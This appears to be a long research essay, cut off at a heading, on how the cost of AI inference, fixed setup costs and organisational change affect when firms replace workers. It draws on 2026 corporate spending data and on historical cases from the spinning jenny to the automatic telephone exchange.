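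Laboratories that use expensive AI researchers to find ways of making inference cheaper could shorten the time that cost limits deployment for everyone else. Competition and imitation pass part of the saving on to other buyers, and the laboratories can then run more AI researchers for the same money. OpenAI says that automated research can bring down the cost of advanced intelligence.

The size of the effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.2 each year, and better chips cut it by a further factor of 1.4. Together they would close a tenfold cost gap in 18 months. The gap would close in 13 months if AI made algorithmic progress 50% faster, and in ten months if AI doubled its pace. Even a large acceleration would therefore save only months on a tenfold gap,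 though it would save years on a much larger one.

AI already does a good deal of the research at frontier AI labs. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help in October, twice the share in March.

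But the agents do badly at the work that matters most here. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, compared with 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs. This weakens the feedback argument but doesn't defeat it, because a programmer can automatically test whether new serving code gives the same answers as the old code in less time. A laboratory can therefore tolerate several failures for each success. A harder problem is that agents may run out of ideas, as they did in METR's speedrun test, where further spending stopped producing gains. Stewart likewise reports that frontier models can't yet automate AI research, according to Epoch AI's benchmark InnovationEval.

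### Experiments need the same chips

Chips that are running AI researchers can't also run experiments. Suppose a laboratory uses 10% of its research chips for AI researchers and 90% for experiments. If it moves another 10% of its research chips to AI researchers, the number of experiments falls by a ninth, so the AI researchers have to make the remaining experiments at least 12.5% more useful on average to make up for the loss.

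OpenAI readily moved chips between uses in August. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed chips for work on other models. Idle chips are evidently rare, so using more chips for agents means taking them from other work.

OpenAI says computing power is one of the limits on research and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be credited to agents alone. Computing power is less of a limit for reinforcement learning, in which models generate huge numbers of practice answers, because cheaper inference also makes those experiments cheaper.

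### A small share of all work

Buyers who can pay more than a human wage for AI labor have already created a large business. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

This spending is still small compared with all office work. Even if every dollar went to replacing the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, it would amount to $1,050 a year for each of them, or about 17 hours' pay at $60 an hour. The customers are all over the world, and many use AI for things no employee would have done. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, while use in other organizations is lower and more uneven.

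A forecaster can infer little about when an insurer will replace its claims staff from the fact that a laboratory spends $7,000 a day on agents for one researcher. Early buyers help the insurer indirectly, because their money pays for more chips and for research into cheaper models. But while chips are scarce, these buyers can also outbid the insurer for computing.

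## When replacing a worker pays for an ordinary firm

Most firms have no stopped factory to restart, so they compare AI with the wages it would save. Inference is only part of what they pay. Somebody also has to connect the AI to the firm's records, rewrite procedures around it, test it and keep it working. Replacing workers saves money if

yearly wages saved > inference + checking + maintenance + (cost of building the system / years of use)

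Spending on wages, inference and checking grows with the amount of work, but building and maintaining the AI system costs roughly the same for a small firm as for a large one.

Suppose an AI system can do half the work of an accounts clerk who costs $60,000 a year. For each clerk, the firm saves $30,000 a year in wages and spends $3,000 on inference and $9,000 on checking its work, for a net saving of $18,000. The system costs $500,000 to build, lasts five years and costs $80,000 a year to maintain, so the fixed cost averages $180,000 a year.

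| Clerks | Saving after inference and checking | Fixed cost | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $72,000 | $180,000 | −$108,000 |
| 10 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $1,800,000 | $180,000 | +$1,620,000 |

Free inference would barely help the smallest firm, which would still lose $96,000 a year. If the fixed cost fell by 90% instead, the firm would gain $54,000.

### The computer vision study

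In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a test of this kind to the whole US economy. They studied computer vision, which is software that recognizes what is in an image and can inspect parts or read medical scans. From a government database of job tasks, they picked 420 that depend on looking at things. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate the work has to be, and estimated what it would cost to train a system to that standard. Then they compared the system's cost over five years with the pay it would replace in firms of different sizes.

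Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery where five bakers, each paid $48,000, spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. They estimate that a system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. At their 5% discount rate, the combined cost is equivalent to about $630,000 a year, before any spending on data or training. Even counting benefits as well as wages, a firm would need roughly 150 bakers to break even.

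Svanberg and colleagues assumed that replacing a full-time worker would take at most $800 of computing a year, about 1% of the cost of employing a baker. Their estimate of how cost limits automation, the best known, therefore depends almost entirely on fixed costs rather than inference.

"Beyond AI Exposure" found that the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for all vision tasks. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The 23% share would rise to 49% with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, and to 88% if a single system could do each task for the entire economy. The estimates are least certain for the roughly 40% of tasks that need more than 95% accuracy, because the cost data didn't cover accuracy that high.

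*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, considers firms that can automate part of a task. Suppose a system that does 80% of $1 million worth of work costs $100,000, and one that does 95% costs $400,000. The better system saves another $150,000 in wages but costs another $300,000, so the firm buys the cheaper one and keeps people for the rest. The researchers estimate that firms building their own systems would automate 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay, mostly through partial automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, since most firms are small. If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared systems, the share of work automated would be 96.7%.

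### Acemoglu's use of the 23%

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23% in a forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he also drew on a finding that AI might affect about 20% of US job tasks, and forecast a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the forecast, explains that his equation multiplies the affected share of GDP by the average cost saving. The affected share is 20% × 23%, or 4.6%, so a gain of about 0.5% over the decade implies an average saving of about 11%. If all of the 20% were worth automating at the same saving, the ten-year gain would be 2.2%.

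So the forecast depends heavily on the 23% figure, which comes from a study of custom-built vision systems. The critique mainly objects that Acemoglu left out AI's most important effects, but the 23% is also a poor guide to a whole decade, because Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at the costs of the time. In their simulation, half of all vision work would be worth automating by 2026 if the cost of a system halved every year, but if it fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating by 2042.

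### What changes when nobody has to train a model

A firm that uses Claude or GPT-6 rents a model that is already trained, and the developer spreads the training cost over millions of customers. This is close to the case in which one system serves the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that computer vision would reach that point soon, because firms keep their images private and salespeople have to win over customers one at a time. They thought language would be easier, since language skills transfer better between settings and firms already have plenty of text. They still expected firms to train models on specialized knowledge, such as details of their products.

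An agent can now often read the product details as part of its input. This replaces a one-time training cost with tokens that the firm pays for on every task. As fixed costs shrink, inference becomes a larger share of the total cost, so the argument about inference cost applies better to today's agents than it did to computer vision.

Some fixed costs remain. Li and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains come only after firms make costly organizational changes. In the McKinsey online session that Estrada reported on, Hämäläinen said that redesigning the surrounding work is a bigger challenge than choosing when to use an agent. A small accounting office may be able to afford the tokens it needs but have nobody to do the redesign.

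### Overspending in 2026

Uber had encouraged its staff to spend on AI, and it used up its 2026 AI budget by April. According to Fortune (2026), it had ranked teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI. Bratton (2026) reported in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* that the technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, went "back to the drawing board". Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool.

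In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), the developer Simon Willison points out that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become. The overrun therefore shows that Uber forecast badly, but it is weak evidence of whether the tokens were worth buying. Willison also calculates that using two tools up to Uber's limit would cost $36,000 a year per engineer, about 11% of the median US pay package for its software engineers. To cover that cost, the tools would have to raise an engineer's output by about 11%.

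Uber couldn't tell whether they did. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect rising AI use to more useful features for customers. An 11% gain would be hard to detect anyway, because the number of useful features varies for many other reasons.

Some users have monthly bills above $150,000, at least 100 times Uber's limit for one tool. Landymore also mentions Max Linder, an engineer in Stockholm whose spending on Claude probably exceeds their salary.

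Large firms also pay more for the same tokens. Willison was using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, but paid each $100 through individual subscriptions that bigger companies can't get. A freelancer can therefore reach cost parity on a task before a large employer does, at least while these subscriptions are subsidized.

In a Capgemini survey of 500 executives, 59% said their organization had spent more on AI than expected over the past year, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Rising AI costs push enterprises towards multi-model strategies* (November 2026). Those organizations went over budget by 24% on average. An overrun of that size would change few choices between AI and a person. Even if it came entirely from higher costs per task, it would raise a cost ratio of 0.10 to about 0.12.

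### Dearer tasks or more of them

A firm's inference bill is

number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

The last term has been falling. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while token use grew by 450%. Together these changes would multiply the average bill by 2.75.

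Bain's figures are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the cost of each AI task. Suppose a firm's AI bill has risen from $10,000 for 10,000 tasks to $27,500. If the firm still gets 10,000 tasks done, the cost of each has risen from $1 to $2.75, and AI has become less competitive with human workers unless the tasks have also become bigger or the results better. But if the firm now gets 55,000 tasks done, each costs 50 cents, and the bill has grown because the firm found many more tasks worth giving to AI.

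The second pattern resembles the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks companies are likewise responding to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work. If he is right, a rising AI bill is evidence that cost is not holding back deployment. McKinsey's account has elements of both patterns. Businesses are asking for much more work, but the models also do more reasoning on each task, and coding agents repeatedly inspect and rewrite whole codebases.

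Neither story fits spending that produces nothing useful, and a leaderboard for token use tends to encourage such spending. A firm can tell these cases apart only if it knows its cost per accepted result, and few do. In the Capgemini survey, 60% of businesses compared total AI spending with the budget, but only a third of leaders could confidently estimate indirect costs such as human oversight and rework. More of them plan to track the cost of a completed piece of work.

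A fixed budget may lead a firm to cut back on AI that is saving it money. If an agent costs $2 per task and saves $20 in wages, the firm gains from every task, but a department that has spent its yearly budget by April may still have to stop using the agent. The firm can correct the budget the next year, so a shortfall can delay replacement by months but probably not by many years.

### Caps, routing and the case against rationing

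Organizations have usually responded to a large bill by limiting spending. In the Capgemini survey, 53% had introduced stricter controls, while only about a fifth had fundamentally rethought their tools, processes or choice of models.

A uniform cap on token spending is simple but crude, because it stops an engineer who turns $5,000 of tokens into $20,000 of useful work but lets another waste $1,000 every month. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion article by Cohen and Joe Mohen, argues that managers should look at the cost of finished work instead of rationing tokens. An agency quoted one of their companies $60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built one did it in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $60 an hour, their time would add about $4,300, so the site would still cost less than a tenth of the quote.

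It's a good example of replacement, since an outside agency lost the work. But it is a single success, judged by people who were already enthusiastic about AI, and an agency's quote includes profit and probably some later support. The article also describes a firm that planned to hire several marketing staff at around $60,000 each and instead hired one at much higher pay. That firm saved money by needing fewer people, and the price of tokens hardly affected the saving.

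Capping ordinary employees' AI use saves very little. Cohen puts a typical office worker's use at about $6 a month, and cites the consultancy Accenture's finding that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill. In October, Accenture began paying centrally for $29 of Claude use per person each month, and employees had to charge anything above that to a project. Accenture denies that this is a firm limit on access. Unlike a cap, the rule lets whoever runs the project weigh the cost of the tokens against the value of the work.

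A firm can also keep the work and make it cheaper. Uber improved its caching, changed the default model and showed engineers what they were spending. Naga said in August that Uber's cost per token had fallen while the number of employees using frontier tools had quadrupled, though he didn't say whether the company was using more computing overall.

A firm can route its work from the start, sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, instead of trying a cheap model first on everything as O'Shei recommends. Suppose a firm makes 100 requests at $1 each and can send 80 of them to a model that costs a tenth as much. The bill falls from $100 to $28. But if four of the 80 fail when the better model would have succeeded, and each failure costs $20 in labor to fix, the firm loses $80, more than the $72 it saved. Routing therefore works best when the firm can predict which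 tasks are easy. People are often bad at this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites experiments in which consultants couldn't reliably tell the tasks AI does well from those where it makes things up.

### Customer service and offshore wages

AI can struggle to compete on price in customer service because human agents can be cheap. Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost over $3, more than with many offshore human agents. An offshore agent who costs $10 an hour and resolves four problems an hour costs $2.50 per problem, while one who works at the same rate in a richer country for $30 an hour costs $7.50. At $3 per problem, a firm would save money by replacing the agent in the richer country but not the offshore one.

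Gartner's reasons are rising data center costs, an end to subsidized prices, and harder cases that use more tokens and need expensive specialists. If tokens make up most of the $3, the forecast is hard to reconcile with how fast prices have fallen. Even if the price of a given level of performance fell by only 40% a year, $3 of inference in 2030 would buy what cost about $23 in early 2026. If the price fell fivefold each year, $3 would buy what cost $1,875. For the forecast to hold, either prices stop falling, the AI handles far harder problems than it does now, or most of the $3 goes to people and software. In the last case, cheaper inference would do little to help AI compete with offshore staff.

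### Whether cost keeps firms from using AI

Surveys that ask about obstacles are more alarming than the overspending figures. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reports a finding by Cloudera that 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans in 2026 because of token costs. This figure combines scaling back with redesigning, and a firm that redesigned its plans by switching half its work to a cheaper model may be automating more than before. Cloudera also sells data and AI software to businesses, so it has an interest in the subject.

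Another survey found that a lack of budget was the biggest barrier to expanding AI use, but most bosses said more money alone wouldn't solve the problem. According to Hale (2026), the larger problems were data and misaligned priorities. Both answers can be true if much of the missing budget would go on cleaning up records and changing how people work.

To estimate how many firms stay out of AI because of its cost, researchers would need to survey firms that don't use it, not those already expanding their use. The survey would need separate questions about token prices, setup costs and the quality of the work. A small firm that answers "too expensive" may mean the $180,000 a year in fixed costs from the clerk example, which it would still have to pay if tokens were free.

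## Earlier technologies that worked before they were cheap

American farmers kept harvesting by hand for about 20 years after they could buy a machine to do it. AT&T, the main US telephone company, opened its first automatic exchange 30 years after an undertaker in Kansas City invented the equipment. The table gives rough dates for seven technologies, though historians dispute several of the dates.

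| Technology | First worked | First worth buying | Common | Price or running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1760s | About 1770, in Britain | 1780s, in Britain | 70 shillings, or 134 days of a spinner's pay |
| Steam engine | 1712 | Soon after, at coal mines | Mid-1800s | 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour at first, 3.5 by the 1830s |
| Mechanical reaper | 1833 | 1850s, on larger farms | 1860s | Paid only above a certain acreage |
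| Farm tractor | By 1910 | 1920s, on some farms | 1950s | Little changed after 1920, while quality doubled |
| Automatic telephone exchange | 1889 | About 1917, in large cities | Late 1930s | Expected to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80% |
| Lithium-ion battery | 1991 (first sale) | 1991 in camcorders, 2020s in many cars | 1990s in electronics | About $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 1991, $180 in 2018 |
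| Concorde | 1969 | 1976, for travelers in a great hurry | Never | About $12,000 for a round trip in its last years |

### Where labor is cheap, the machine can wait

The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed in Lancashire in the 1760s, let one person turn many spindles with a single wheel. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories. Britain imported only 1.6 times as much raw cotton as France, so the difference in industry size explains little of the gap. The French also knew about the machine, since a government inspector had sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to get one.

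The economic historian Robert Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that the jenny paid in Britain and not in France because British labor was expensive relative to equipment. He calculated the yearly return *r* that satisfies

price of jenny = Σ (daily wage × days saved − maintenance) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

over a ten-year life. In his main case, a woman spins part-time at home for the equivalent of 100 full days a year. The jenny triples her output per hour, so she can produce the same yarn in 33 days and save 67.

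| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days of pay needed to buy it | 134 | 311 |
| Yearly saving after maintenance | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Return if she spins the same amount of yarn | 38% | 2.5% |
| Return if she works the same hours | 139% | 54% |

Other investments returned about 15%, so on these figures a jenny was worth buying for an English spinner but not for a French one. Allen estimated a return of −5.2% in India, where wages were even lower, though he had to infer the price of a jenny there.

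The last row comes from Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese's *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (2011). They object that Allen's spinner buys an expensive machine and leaves it idle for two thirds of the time she used to spend spinning. If she keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the jenny is profitable in both countries. Their calculation assumes yarn keeps its old price, which would not last once thousands of spinners had jennies. But the old price should have held for the first French buyers, so it is hard to see why a return of over 50% attracted so few people in France.

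Historians also dispute Allen's wage estimates. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, in *Losing the thread*, collected records of hand spinners' pay and found low wages. If English spinners earned half of what Allen assumed, his own method would give a return of about 8%, and the jenny would not have been worth buying in England either. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replies that these records reveal little about the incentive to mechanize, and offers new evidence for his estimates. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, found that industry grew fastest in English counties that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics. That result compares counties within England, so it doesn't directly test whether high English wages explain the difference from France, but it suggests that having people who could build and repair machines mattered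 at least as much as the wage.

The jenny is therefore a weaker example of the effect of wages than it first appears. American farming offers better ones.

### The threshold model

Obed Hussey sold his first mechanical reaper in 1833, but farmers didn't buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s, according to Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*. The economist Paul David proposed in the 1960s that most farms had been too small. A reaper costs about the same per year on any farm, while the wages it saves grow with the area harvested, so it pays only above a threshold:

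threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labor saved per acre × daily wage)

Suppose a reaper costs $25 a year and saves half a day of work per acre. At a wage of $1 a day, it pays for itself on farms larger than 50 acres. If the wage rises to $1.25, that threshold falls to 40 acres, and every farm between 40 and 50 acres has a reason to buy one, even though the machine is no better or cheaper. According to a Richmond Fed article on the debate, David thought this had happened in the Midwest, where railroad building pushed up wages relative to the price of reapers while farms were also getting larger. The Civil War of 1861 to 1865 fits the same account. It took men away from farms, and sales of reapers and mowers reached about 250,000, twice as many as in the five years before.

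The model wrongly assumes that each farm had to own its machine. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found that a surprising number of early reaper buyers were small farmers. Some shared a machine or cut their neighbors' grain for a fee. In the example, two 25-acre farms could reach the 50-acre threshold by sharing a reaper.

The ten-clerk break-even point in the previous section is the same kind of threshold. Firms that rent a model share the cost of training it, much as farmers shared reapers, but they find it harder to share the cost of adapting it to their own records and procedures.

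### Slow adoption without reluctance

For a long time, economists thought American farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't. Tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought them much faster in the later period.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the farmers were right to wait. Horses needed more labor than tractors did, so a rise in wages raised the cost of using horses more than the cost of using tractors. If a field takes two days to plow with horses and half a day with a tractor, a $1 rise in the daily wage adds $2 to the cost of plowing with horses and 50 cents to the cost of plowing with a tractor. But farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half over the next four years, and doubled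 only between 1940 and 1950, when tractor use took off. On Manuelli and Seshadri's index, the quality of the average tractor also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 while its price barely changed, so a tractor of a given quality became cheaper. An earlier estimate they cite shows this quality-adjusted price dropping steeply until the mid-1920s and changing little after that.

Their model assumes that farmers rent whatever they need and always choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and labor. It closely reproduces the actual spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960, including the slow start. They estimate that a 1% fall in the cost of tractor work relative to horse work raised the ratio of tractor work to horse work by about 5.5%, so modest changes in wages and tractor quality could cause a large shift. When they hold wages at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer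 tractors in the late 1950s than farmers actually had. When they hold quality at its 1910 level, the shortfall is much larger.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that adoption can be slow even without reluctance, though farmers may still have been reluctant. They chose some of the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also smoothed prices and wages over five years, which they say partly stands in for the cost of changing over.

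The improvement in quality also makes the tractor a less clear example of a machine that worked but was too expensive, because early tractors couldn't do all of a farm's work. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describe a long period when farms kept both tractors and horses, mainly because of these limits. A farmer who had to keep feeding the horses saved much less by buying a tractor. Similarly, a firm saves much less by using AI for most of a job if it still has to employ somebody for the rest. In both cases, the buyer may say that the machine is too expensive, although the underlying problem is that it can't do all the work.

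### Who bought the expensive versions

Early steam engines used too much fuel for most purposes. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came* puts the consumption of the first Newcomen engines at about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. At that rate, a ten-horsepower engine running continuously would burn nearly five tons a day. Coal mines needed to pump out water, and they could afford to run the engines because coal was cheap on site. The article quotes Allen's view that the location of coal mines determined where the engines spread, and that people elsewhere knew about them but had little use for them.

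Later engineers cut the fuel that steam engines needed. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), John Smeaton's best Newcomen engine burned 17.6 pounds of fuel per horsepower-hour, James Watt's burned 8.8, and by the mid-1830s improved versions of Watt's engine burned 3.5. The early engines also moved too unevenly to drive mill machinery, so mills kept their waterwheels.

Steam then overtook water power in Britain without ever becoming cheaper. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* estimates that by the 1840s the best engines cost just under £15 a year per horsepower to run, and that water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the century. But the difference had become small, and a mill with a steam engine didn't have to be on a river, which buyers evidently thought was worth the extra cost. Even so, Crafts (2004),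 in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, found that steam contributed little to British economic growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention.

Lithium-ion batteries also started with buyers who could accept a high price. Sony sold the first ones in 1991 for use in camcorders. At $7,500 per kilowatt-hour, a camcorder battery holding a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour would have cost $75, which was expensive for a battery but tolerable in an expensive device that had to be light. A 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost $450,000. By 2018 the same car battery cost about $11,000. An article listed in the writer Gwern Branwen's "experience curve" directory puts the total fall in battery prices at 97% over three decades, or about 11% a year. Sales of camcorders, laptops and phones paid for much of the early production, and manufacturers learned to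 make batteries cheaply enough for cars.

Electric cars reached price parity with gasoline cars at different times in different places. In China, where many electric cars cost less than similar gasoline models, nearly half of the new cars sold in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids, compared with about a tenth in the United States. Yet only about one in ten cars on Chinese roads was electric, because people keep the cars they already have.

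Special buyers don't always lead to a mass market. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. If a ticket cost $4,000 more each way than an ordinary one and saved four hours, it made sense only for travelers who valued their time at $1,000 an hour or more. Those travelers could fill a few flights a day, but there weren't enough of them to pay for many aircraft. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, so the makers had little chance to learn to build them more cheaply. Manufacturing experience could also do little to reduce the large fuel bill, and the sonic boom kept the plane from flying at full speed over most land. The two airlines that flew Concorde retired it without a supersonic replacement.

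Unlike Concorde, steam engines and batteries had an early market big enough to support further work, and engineers could still find large savings. AI has such a market, with OpenAI and Anthropic together earning revenue at a rate of over $100 billion a year. Developers have also found large savings, at least for abilities they have managed to reproduce in smaller models. An ability that only a very large model can ever have would be more like Concorde, because there would be less room to reduce its cost.

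### The lag after a technology pays

Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone exchange in 1889. It let callers connect calls without an operator, eventually by turning a dial. AT&T employed so many operators that it had good reason to adopt the technology, but it did not convert its last exchange to dial service until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company records, census data and thousands of newspaper reports to find out why the change took so long.

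For roughly the first three decades, automatic telephone exchanges weren't good enough for AT&T. Its tests in the early 1900s found neither better service nor significant savings. Some small independent companies did buy them in those years, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. These companies were special users too, because their alternative at night was often no service at all.

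By 1917 automatic telephone switches matched operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T advised its regional companies to adopt them in large cities. It installed the first in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. But the rest of the business still depended on operators, who helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote billing tickets. Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialing. They were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a numbered dial until letters were printed next to the numbers. Regulators also had to approve new prices. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

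Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm may refuse even a free machine. Suppose automating the switchboard alone saves 10 cents a call, but the new equipment's poor fit with manual billing and the old telephones costs 15 cents. The firm loses 5 cents a call even before paying for the machine. If it also automates the other work, it saves another 10 cents and the mismatch disappears, so it gains 20 cents a call. But it must then pay to change everything, so it waits until the savings justify the full cost.

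Reorganization doesn't account for the whole delay after 1919. In a town with *Q* subscribers, there are *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual service became very complicated in large cities, so automatic exchanges saved far more there:

| US cities, by size in 1910 | At least partly on dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 50 largest | 98% |
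| 51st to 100th | 79% |
| 101st to 500th | 31% |
| Smaller | 7% |

Much of the long tail of adoption therefore consists of towns where the machine wasn't yet worth the money. Large cities are a better guide to the adoption lag, which was about 20 years or less there.

AT&T's monopoly might explain why it was slow to adopt automatic exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross respond that regulation encouraged AT&T to invest in equipment, and that Britain and Australia took just as long. But both countries had state telephone monopolies, so neither case shows what would have happened if a new company with automatic exchanges had been able to compete for AT&T's customers.

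Across many technologies, the lags are shorter than AT&T's but still long. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Diesel locomotives took 25 years. Hybrid corn took only four to 12, depending on the region, and didn't require farmers to change much about how they worked. These figures overstate the lag after parity, because the technologies were often still improving, and wages rising, while they spread, so many buyers were right to wait for part of that time.

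### Whether AI is like these technologies

Roodman and Bye report that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, so one year of decline for AI equals 18 years for batteries. The other columns below follow from these multiples and their estimate that AI prices fall 13-fold a year.

| Technology | AI's price fell faster by | Implied yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
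|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | | 92% | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 47% | 3.6 years |
| Computing | 6 times | 35% | 5.4 years |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 13% | 16 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 times | 5% | 48 years |

Engineers took more than a century to cut steam engines' coal use 13-fold, which is about how much AI prices fall in a year on this measure.

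The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead. A kilowatt-hour is the same product every year, while a cheap new model that matches an expensive old one's test score may be worse at other work. The AI figures also cover only a few years of a young technology. AI still leads at the more cautious rate of a 4.7-fold yearly fall for two-year-old scores, which is more than twice as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing and 11 times as fast as the fall for batteries. But Zhu's quality-adjusted index, which fell by about 40% a year, would put AI slightly behind DNA sequencing and a little ahead of computing.

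Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, raises the more damaging objection that the price of a benchmark score leaves out the cost of retries and human checking. This is like tracking the price of a tractor without counting the driver, the fuel and the horses that the farmer still had to keep.

Low wages should delay AI less than they delayed earlier machines. If inference is the only cost, its price must fall another tenfold to match wages in a country where people earn a tenth as much. That takes 11 months at AI's rate of price decline and 16 years at the rate for batteries.

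Software also spreads differently from equipment. Every farm needed its own tractor, and a cheaper battery doesn't improve the cars already on the road. But when developers find a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing, the chips already in data centers can do ten times as much of it. Farmers who had already paid for healthy horses had a reason to delay buying a tractor, but employers pay wages every month, so replacing workers doesn't waste an earlier purchase. Companies still have to build and power more data centers to run more agents than better software allows.

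The telephone exchange is the strongest precedent against expecting rapid replacement, because cheaper equipment did little to solve AT&T's problem. Feigenbaum and Gross draw the parallel with AI, noting that firms adopted it quickly for narrow tasks such as detecting fraud, which fit into existing work, and more slowly for drug discovery, where many other steps have to change too.

AI could be easier to fit into existing work than the dial exchange was. A dial exchange couldn't understand a caller who asked for a person by name, so everybody had to change their habits. An AI agent can read the same emails and use the same software as the employee it replaces, and it may also be able to do some of the reorganizing. But somebody still has to decide what the agent is allowed to do, who checks its work and who is responsible for its mistakes, and cheaper tokens don't make firms settle those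 questions faster. If firms take even as long as farmers took with hybrid corn, the adoption lag will be several times longer than the 11 months it takes the price of AI to fall tenfold.

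## How a cost gap converts into years of delay

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders included the cost of inference as an explicit step in their forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

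| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Inference costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
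| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Sanders has pointed out that the same paper gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, and that AGI regardless of price is much more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI.

Cheap inference is the least likely of the forecast's ten steps, but even if it were certain, the probabilities of the other nine would multiply to only 2.5%.

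### Where the 16% comes from

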